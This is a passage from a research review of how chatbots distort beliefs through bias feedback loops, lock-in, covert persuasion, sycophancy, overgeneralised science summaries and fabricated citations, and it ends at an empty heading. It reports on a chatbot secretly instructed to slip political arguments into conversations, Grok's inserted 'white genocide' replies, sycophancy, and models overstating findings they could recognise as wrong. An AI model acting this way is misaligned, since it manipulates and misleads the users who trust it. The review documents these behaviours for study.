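The classifier enlarged the bias because only 63% of the answers it learned from were accurate. Suppose the faces give no clue to the answers, and 53% of the answers are "sad". A system that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them, while one that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%. Training for accuracy therefore favours the more extreme system. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. When they trained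 it on accurate answers with the same share of "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points.

Whether a bias keeps growing depends on how much the system enlarges people's bias and how much of the system's bias people then pick up. In the faces task, a bias of about 3 points in people became about 15 points in the classifier, and the next group of people picked up about 6 of those, so one trip round the loop roughly doubled the bias. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside an algorithm that overstated it by 25 points. Their estimates rose by about 2 points, or by 5 in a longer version. For the bias to grow in this task, a system would have to enlarge people's bias at least fivefold.

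Glickman and Sharot tested only one pass through the loop, because they never retrained the classifier on the second group's answers. They also found that the loop can work in people's favour. An algorithm that always gave the right percentage of dots reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though both had influenced them by about the same amount.

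Other results suggest that models can influence people strongly or weakly, depending on the subject. In hiring experiments in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), people adopted a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. But when 266 people discussed controversial topics with a chatbot in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot shifted towards their views.

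### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop will eventually make a whole population settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly shift. In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of people estimate the same quantity. In each round, every person makes a new, noisy measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI combines everyone's estimates. Each side treats the other's estimates as independent evidence, although they already include its own earlier estimates.

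Suppose there are N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. Each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is below one, the recycled confidence fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is above one, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so the group becomes certain of a false value that depends heavily on its early measurements. For 100 people, weights of 0.05 give a product of 0.25 and the group finds the truth, while weights of 0.2 give a product of 4 and the group becomes certain of a false value.

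With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in if the AI added up people's confidence as though each person had separate evidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1 / (N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows.

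They also simulated 100 users who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics from a Reddit debate forum, the users converged near one extreme. However, the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated both the users and the authority, so its own tendencies may explain some of the convergence.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a set of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

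They also expected the trend to turn downward whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study, though results on other measures were mixed for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

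These drops are weak evidence for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues measured what people typed, not what they believed, and people may have started using the new versions for a narrower range of tasks. The researchers also couldn't tell from the logs whether a new version had learned from people influenced by an older one. They say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they suggest experiments that randomly alter the chatbot answers people see.

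### How cheap answers could thin out rare knowledge

A population could also lose knowledge without coming to believe anything false, if people stop looking beyond the usual answers. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulated this with 25 learners. The simulation represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Learners can pay full price to sample from the whole curve, or pay less for an AI sample that always comes from near the middle. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge, and learners earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the true curve.

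Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the true curve on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap:

| Discount on AI samples | Gap after nine generations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.40 |

The paper reports that public knowledge ends up 2.3 times further from the truth with the 20% discount and 3.2 times further with the 50% discount, but the gaps in the table imply that it ends up more than four times further with the 50% discount.

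The simulation's main assumption is that the AI never supplies knowledge more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle of the curve, which excludes over 40% of it. If the AI covers everything within two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The simulation also assumes that every ten rounds a new generation takes current public knowledge to be all there is to know. Without these generations, rare knowledge becomes scarcer, but the loss doesn't keep getting worse. Learners can limit the damage if they notice quickly that rare knowledge has become more valuable.

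Models mostly give the same few answers when asked for a tree or a metaphor, which lends some support to the simulation's main assumption. But a chatbot that searches the web can also make an obscure paper easier to find, and the simulation includes no easy way to reach rare knowledge.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes another route to collapse, in which people stop making the effort that produces shared knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and adds a little to what other doctors know. If an AI supplies the diagnosis, the patient may do just as well, but other doctors learn less. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this model predicts collapse only under some conditions. Collapse is unlikely if professional norms or curiosity keep people working things out for themselves.

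### Shared and personalised writing assistants

A shared AI assistant can make people's writing less varied even if the model is never retrained. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which each writer has a preferred style. A writer's conformity, λ, is the fraction of the distance they move from that style towards the assistant's, from 0 to 1. If everyone has the same λ, the difference between any two writers' styles shrinks in the long run to 1 − λ of its original size.

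Suppose one author prefers to write "perhaps" 10 times per 10,000 words and another prefers 2, the assistant they share writes it 4 times, and conformity is 0.5.

| Illustrative long-run uses of "perhaps" | Author A | Author B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Shared assistant, never retrained | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Shared assistant, retrained on both authors | 8 | 4 | 4 |
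| Personalised, two-thirds of feedback from own writing | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Personalised, all feedback from own writing | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Retraining the shared assistant changes the styles the authors end up with, but not how much those styles differ. In the researchers' simulations, however, retraining did reduce variety further when some authors conformed more than others. Variety disappears only if every author ends up aiming for the same style, for instance because they all conform fully.

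Thejaswi and colleagues also ask how much authors would choose to conform. In their model, b is the reward for writing like the assistant (for example, because reviewers find the text clearer), c is the loss from abandoning one's own style, and θ is the value of standing out from other authors. If these are the same for everyone and b is more than twice θ, each author chooses a conformity of (b − θ) / (b − θ + c), but the group would do best with (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c). With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, authors choose 2/3, while the best level for the group is 1/2. Authors conform too much because each one ignores how conforming makes the others stand out less. If nobody values standing out, conforming does no harm and the text becomes easier to read.

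These results concern style, and the researchers didn't estimate any of the numbers from real authors. Personalisation would be less attractive for beliefs, because an assistant that learns mainly from one user can preserve that user's mistakes along with their individuality. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that personalised models replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### Fresh data, competing models and people who resist

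The loop weakens when new human text keeps entering it, or when models differ enough to offset each other's errors. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested both effects with small language models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then retrained the models for ten rounds on their combined output. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

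A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. A group of four did best on average over the ten rounds, and the group of 16 started badly but improved. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round also helped, though less than using several models. The single-model collapse was worse with larger models, but even these had only about 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading chatbots.

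In the experiment, the models differed because each had learned from separate text. Competing companies train on much of the same web, so having several chatbots on the market may not provide the same protection.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also finds an advantage for separate systems, using a mathematical model. People in the model average their neighbours' beliefs with the output of an AI that learns from everyone. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably brings people closer to the truth across different social networks. Separate AIs that learn from people who know about particular topics reliably improve learning. Nobody in the model receives new evidence after the start, so it can't show how much new evidence would help.

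Another approach is to stop models from counting the same evidence twice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to discount reports that only repeat earlier AI output. In a loop with simulated people, measures of drift and error fell by 65–91% on average. Real text rarely shows so clearly where its claims came from, so the article about films would look like independent evidence.

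*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) studied repeated exchanges between people and AI, though with stories instead of beliefs. Over 25 rounds, 879 people and GPT-4o rewrote each other's stories in networks of people, AI or an equal mixture of both. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that the AI-only networks lost variety, while the mixed ones balanced creativity and variety better.

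AI can also contribute strategies that people would rarely find. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes an experiment in which three AI agents joined the first generation of players in a task. A counterintuitive strategy, which only one person in 600 discovered alone, then spread and survived through four later all-human generations.

People sometimes resist a model's influence once they notice it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became less common from about April 2024, soon after researchers identified such words as typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta think authors began avoiding them, since the drop started before GPT-4o was released in May. "Significant", a more ordinary word that ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Authors were probably still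 using models but removing the words that revealed this. A biased argument is harder to remove, because most people in the co-writing experiments never noticed that their assistant was biased.

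## How often these effects reach people in ordinary use

A chatbot's effect on a population's beliefs depends on how often people have distorting conversations with it and how far each conversation moves them. Suppose one such conversation shifts the average person by 10 points on a 0–100 scale. If one person in fifty has one in a year, average opinion moves by 10 / 50 = 0.2 points, even if none of the effect fades. Survey experiments assign everyone in the treated group to have the conversation, so they measure the size of the shift but not how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

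### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tried to measure both. They built a general-purpose chatbot along the lines of ChatGPT and emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use it. For four weeks they paid people to do tasks with it, such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that the chatbot would become familiar. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups:

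- For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- Another 1,106 used the ordinary version.
- The remaining 632 used the ordinary version for eight weeks and then, as part of the final survey, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

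The hidden instruction was for the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, then add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention UBI at least once. People in that group averaged about 65 conversations, and UBI came up in 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person.

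| Shift towards the chatbot's side (plausible range) | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support in an imagined ballot (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

For the last row, the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against.

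### Few openings and weak arguments

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign (0.36 SD against 0.034 SD). Velez and colleagues emphasise that persuasive conversations rarely arise naturally, but judging by their figures, the weakness of each mention probably mattered more than the number of people who missed it. With the hidden instruction, the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side rose by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, its effect on the people it reached was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 SD. On that assumption, limited reach halved the effect, which leaves a factor of about five between 0.07 and 0.36 SD.

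A passing mention contains much less argument than a conversation devoted to UBI. The sentences that named UBI totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one. The effect may also have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had a conversation suited to UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. This is only a hint, because who fell into that group depended on how they used the chatbot.

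In a separate test during the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Their opinions shifted by 0.17 SD, and the shift was still 0.10 SD three weeks later. This result also suggests that covert argument can work reasonably well when the user is already discussing the subject.

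Having persuasive conversations with the chatbot more often didn't clearly shift people's opinions further. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but their opinions moved by about the same amount.

### How far the result extends

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracies. To have a large effect, a company would have to argue openly and often, which would make its campaign easier to detect and regulate and might drive users away.

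The evidence that users would stop using the chatbot is fairly weak. People in the covert group rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 SD), but they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

The main result has borderline statistical significance. The preregistered one-sided test gave p = 0.025, but the plausible range starts at zero. Seven weekly surveys during the campaign showed no clear effect. For the imagined ballot, however, the range extends to 3.7 points, which could decide many elections. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the effect was so small, which means we don't know how long either effect lasted.

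Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, the subject comes up naturally in talk about work and money, and paying for ten conversations a week created more chances to raise it. Other features limited persuasion, since a determined company could raise the topic more than once in a conversation, train the model to be more persuasive, or slant its answers on many subjects at once. The experiment tested one cautious campaign on one issue over eight weeks, so it can't rule out a larger effect from years of use.

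### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

A covert campaign would have even fewer opportunities on most political subjects. In the field experiment, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* estimates from April and May 2026 data that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about politics, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, which is about one in 6,700 of all American conversations with Claude.

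These shares rise when people have a reason to ask. In states that held primaries in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later. People who look something up before voting may also be less sure of their views than the average participant in an experiment, so the information could affect them more.

People may also avoid a chatbot that announces its purpose. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain. People found openly persuasive contact less acceptable than informative contact, and contact from an AI less acceptable than contact from a human. These results give the argument from exposure less support than they first appear to, because persuasive intent reduced people's willingness to take part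 only in Britain, and the AI label had no consistent effect on willingness in either country. Participants were also reacting to descriptions rather than real conversations.

### The Grok episode

A company can reach more users by having its chatbot raise a subject even in unrelated conversations. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with 'white genocide'?* (2025) describes Grok doing this in response to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied about attacks on white farmers.

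Users noticed within days. The replies disappeared, and xAI said that an "unauthorised modification" had directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that when journalists asked, Grok had attributed the replies to an instruction from its creators. Chatbots can also fabricate accounts of their own instructions, so Grok's answer was poor evidence, but xAI's statement broadly agreed with it.

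The episode supports the idea that crude insertion gets caught, but this one was unusually easy to catch because the answers were public and had nothing to do with the questions. A slanted answer to a private question about South Africa would have looked much more normal. We hear about the attempts that people detect, so we can't infer from the known cases how many others went unnoticed. Nobody measured whether Grok's replies changed anyone's beliefs.

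### Distortion in real conversations

Chatbots can also mislead people without a deliberate campaign, and the shortage of openings matters much less in those cases because someone who asks for help has already chosen the subject and wants an answer. To find out how often such conversations go wrong, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude models label 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

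They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- **Reality distortion**, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- **Value judgement distortion**, where the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot.
- **Action distortion**, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages the chatbot wrote.

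The first is closest to belief distortion. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking the chatbot for opening their eyes or acting on a conspiracy theory it had endorsed. Sharma and colleagues regard the 0.048% figure as a minimum, because people often don't say what they came to believe or did next.

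The risk varied greatly by subject. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases, across all three kinds, was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health, and under 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. Reality distortion most often came from the AI agreeing with what the user already thought, followed by unwarranted precision about things nobody could know, and only rarely from outright fabrication.

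The rates are rough. In a check against human raters, the labels were within one severity level more than 95% of the time, but this counts a "severe" label as correct even when a person would call the case moderate. Small errors also matter a great deal because severe cases are so rare. If the labelling model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. An initial screening step removed most irrelevant conversations, which should have reduced this problem.

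The finding about fabrication needs more caution, because a model reading a transcript can easily detect flattery but may miss a plausible false date. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that the company's tool produces summaries of groups of conversations that sometimes "assume the worst". Sharma and colleagues used such summaries to rank the causes of distortion, so the ranking is less reliable than the overall rates, which came from labels that included a "none" option.

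The researchers also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, especially from about June. The increase might reflect new models, different users, or people becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Their ratings were much lower when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

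### From a rate to a number of people

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and the same rate of severe reality distortion would have

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

such conversations every day. Sharma and colleagues give this figure as an illustration, and the rate for other companies' chatbots could be quite different.

The number of people affected depends on how severe cases are spread among users. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 520 a year. If every conversation carried the same risk, that person's chance of at least one severe case in a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.00076)^520, or about 33%. If all the severe cases instead came from 1% of users, each of those users would have about 40 a year, which looks more like the spirals of delusion in published chat logs. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they can't say which pattern is closer to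 the truth, though the large differences between subjects make an even spread unlikely.

### Errors and agreement when people ask for help

Milder agreement is far more common than these severe cases. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* draws on a million conversations that Anthropic sampled from March and April 2026, and examines those in which people asked what they should do. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Training can change the rate quickly, since Anthropic reports that sycophancy in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The figures don't measure how many of these users came away with a false belief.

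People also use chatbots for consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. A Stanford group found such tasks in over half of about 250,000 conversations, using summary data that Anthropic gave to outside researchers. In nearly three quarters of the conversations, people set the direction themselves, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. It is reassuring that people keep this much control, but they can rewrite a paragraph thoroughly without removing a false claim.

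How often users question an answer is a better guide to whether they accept errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 replies to chatbots in two public collections. When an answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed it. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of such answers, while many other conversations contained little questioning.

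We can't infer from this rate how many errors users catch. The data include only answers that got a reply, so they omit users who left to look something up and users who believed the answer and closed the window. Many users who asked for support asked the same chatbot that had made the claim. The answers often gave them little else to check. About 32% used language that invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is probably smaller, because the word search that found such language made mistakes and the saved records were missing some of the sources users saw.

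None of these studies measured how often people leave an ordinary conversation believing a factual error. Such false beliefs could outnumber the severe cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tenth of 100 million daily conversations ask a factual question, the chatbot gets 5% of those wrong, and users believe half of the wrong answers. That would produce 100,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 250,000 new false beliefs a day, most of them probably trivial.

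The same chatbot would give 9.5 million correct answers a day, and some would replace false beliefs. To find the net effect, researchers would need to know what people would have believed without the chatbot. They could randomly give some people access to one for several months, leave others to their usual sources, and test both groups on questions they had wanted answered.

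## What happens to scientific findings in AI summaries and answers

Most people never read the paper that reports a scientific finding. Researchers condense the paper into an abstract, and a language model may then summarise the abstract, cite it in an answer, or draw on it when someone asks about their symptoms. The finding can lose part of its meaning at each step, and a reader who hasn't seen the original is unlikely to notice.

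### How many people ask

In June 2026, 51% of American adults said they use AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports from the June survey that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. College graduates are nearly twice as likely as people who never went to college to use them for health (44% compared with 23%).

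An earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, found that 22% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 85% for doctors and other providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 22% and 34% isn't all due to growth. Both cover health only, and the share who ask chatbots about other sciences could be quite different.

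Users have some doubts about chatbots' health information. In the October survey, only 18% rated it extremely or very accurate, Healthcare Dive reports. But 95% of the health users in the June survey found it at least somewhat helpful.

### From "reduced" to "reduces"

Suppose an abstract reads, "The spray reduced symptoms in this trial of 120 adults with mild hay fever," and a model summarises it as "The spray reduces hay fever symptoms." The summary turns a result about 120 people into a claim that seems to cover anyone with hay fever. A parent who reads it might expect the spray to help a child with severe hay fever, although the trial included no children and no severe cases.

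Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models make this kind of change. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as general if it described a whole category of people or things without a number or qualifier, stated the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows how often general conclusions appeared in 100 medical abstracts and in the models' summaries of them.

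| Texts with a general conclusion | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| *Older models* | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 | 51% | not tested |
| *Newer models, tested in March 2025* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
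| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

Eighty of the abstracts had no general conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee told LLaMA 3.3 not to introduce inaccuracies, it added a general conclusion to 73 of them.

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary would draw a general conclusion (1.9 times, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they didn't test that explanation. By contrast, in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, an instruction to be accurate sharply reduced GPT-4o's false claims. One difference is that "the spray reduces symptoms" contains no obvious falsehood, so a general request for accuracy may not lead a model to keep the past tense. That could explain why the request didn't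 help, but not why it made general conclusions more likely. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers instead have their models report results in the past tense.

Newer models usually generalised more than older ones from the same company. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this is partly because raters in post-training prefer confident answers. They recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the share of general conclusions from 20% to 40%, and the test for a difference came close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.064).

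### How the summaries compare with human ones

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by experts for other experts. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, in the paper's words. That figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which exaggerates how much more likely an outcome is when the outcome is common. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad generalisation, for example, their odds would be 20 / 80 = 0.25. The models' odds would be 0.25 × 4.85 = 1.21, or 1.21 / 2.21 = 55% of summaries, a little under three times the human rate.

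Writing by experts for other experts is also a high standard for comparison. The public is more likely to read press releases and news stories, whose writers have more reason to exaggerate, and earlier studies found that scientists and journalists often overgeneralise too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would be better informed by reading the news instead of an AI summary.

General conclusions aren't always misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether summaries matched the original texts, not whether the broader claims were true. Some changes were slight, as when DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract had "was associated". Other changes could affect treatment. One trial concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes.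 LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, although the conclusion it was summarising didn't mention safety.

### How readers take a general claim

These changes distort beliefs only if readers think the general wording applies more widely than the original. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees and two AI models to rate how widely conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Each conclusion came in a general version ("statins reduce"), a past-tense version or a hedged one.

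The general versions scored 0.36 points higher than the past-tense versions and 0.30 points higher than the hedged ones. Laypeople also thought the conclusions applied more widely than experts in the relevant fields did, by 0.32 points compared with psychologists and 0.48 points compared with biomedical researchers. A scientist who writes "statins reduce" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings than laypeople did.

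The effect of the wording is modest. Switching from the general version to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's, so careful wording may help laypeople less, even though they need it more. Participants found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the general ones, so careful wording needn't make a finding less believable.

Peters and colleagues also asked people and ChatGPT-5 which wording best reports a typical significant result. Only 6% of people chose the general claim with no qualifier, and 64% preferred "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the general claim 52% of the time, and its answers often included the explanation that this wording was clearer for non-experts. Participants judged single sentences, so we don't know how much broader their beliefs would be after reading a whole AI summary.

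### Overstatement in later models

Researchers have tested later models for other kinds of overstatement. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries in total. According to an automated scoring system, unsupported claims were the most common failure for all three models.

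In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from papers that a conference had just accepted, which Zyskind kept out of the models' searches. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and usually suggested that earlier papers had done most of the work. When models said a cited paper answered or nearly answered a question, they were wrong in 34 of 43 cases. When asked to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

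The models could evidently identify most of these overstatements but made them anyway. A reader of an answer containing one would form a false belief about what scientists already know. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers. This resembles Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that newer models generalised more, although the tasks are too different for either study to confirm the other.

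Asking a model to check a summary against the paper may therefore help, but older models were poor at it. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on turning papers into policy briefs, found that leading models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported. It attributes this partly to the models overlooking caveats in the original paper.

Some of the overstatement may come from the abstract itself, since even a faithful summary of an overconfident abstract would mislead readers. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a model often has only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) suggests that models relying on abstracts may report results with too much certainty, though the study covered only one model and a few journals from one publisher.

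### Citations to missing and retracted work

AI systems sometimes cite sources that don't exist, which leaves readers unable to use them to check a claim. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The fake references were hard to spot because they often combined real authors' names with made-up titles.

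Web search has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web links that ten systems gave as sources. Between 5% and 18% didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of these links may once have worked.

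"Deep research" systems, which run many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. Most of that difference came from Google's system, which invented 13.3%, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. In a separate test, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on medical questions didn't work, compared with 4.0% on mathematics. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, confirmed dead links fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it.

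Without web access, newer AI models may give readers more fake references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares older and newer versions of several open models and finds that the newer ones cite far more works. In every pair, the newer model gave more fake references per answer, even when the share of its references that were fake hadn't grown. A plausible explanation is that developers trained the newer models to search and cite, and the models keep citing when they can't search.

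Some of these references end up in published research, which makes them more convincing. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated citation rose tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, which is still under 0.4%.

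A source can also be real but no longer accepted by scientists. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no for 82–88% of them. They often explained that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were checking the text for a notice instead of recalling news of the retraction. When they recognised a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

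These models ran offline, whereas a chatbot that searches the web can look for the retraction notice. The offline models wrongly labelled a valid paper as retracted in only about 0.1% of their answers, but they were poor at judging papers for themselves. When Thelwall asked whether published articles contained "clear errors" of method, Gemma 3's answer was yes for at least 97% of the articles in every journal tested.

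### Real sources that don't support the claim

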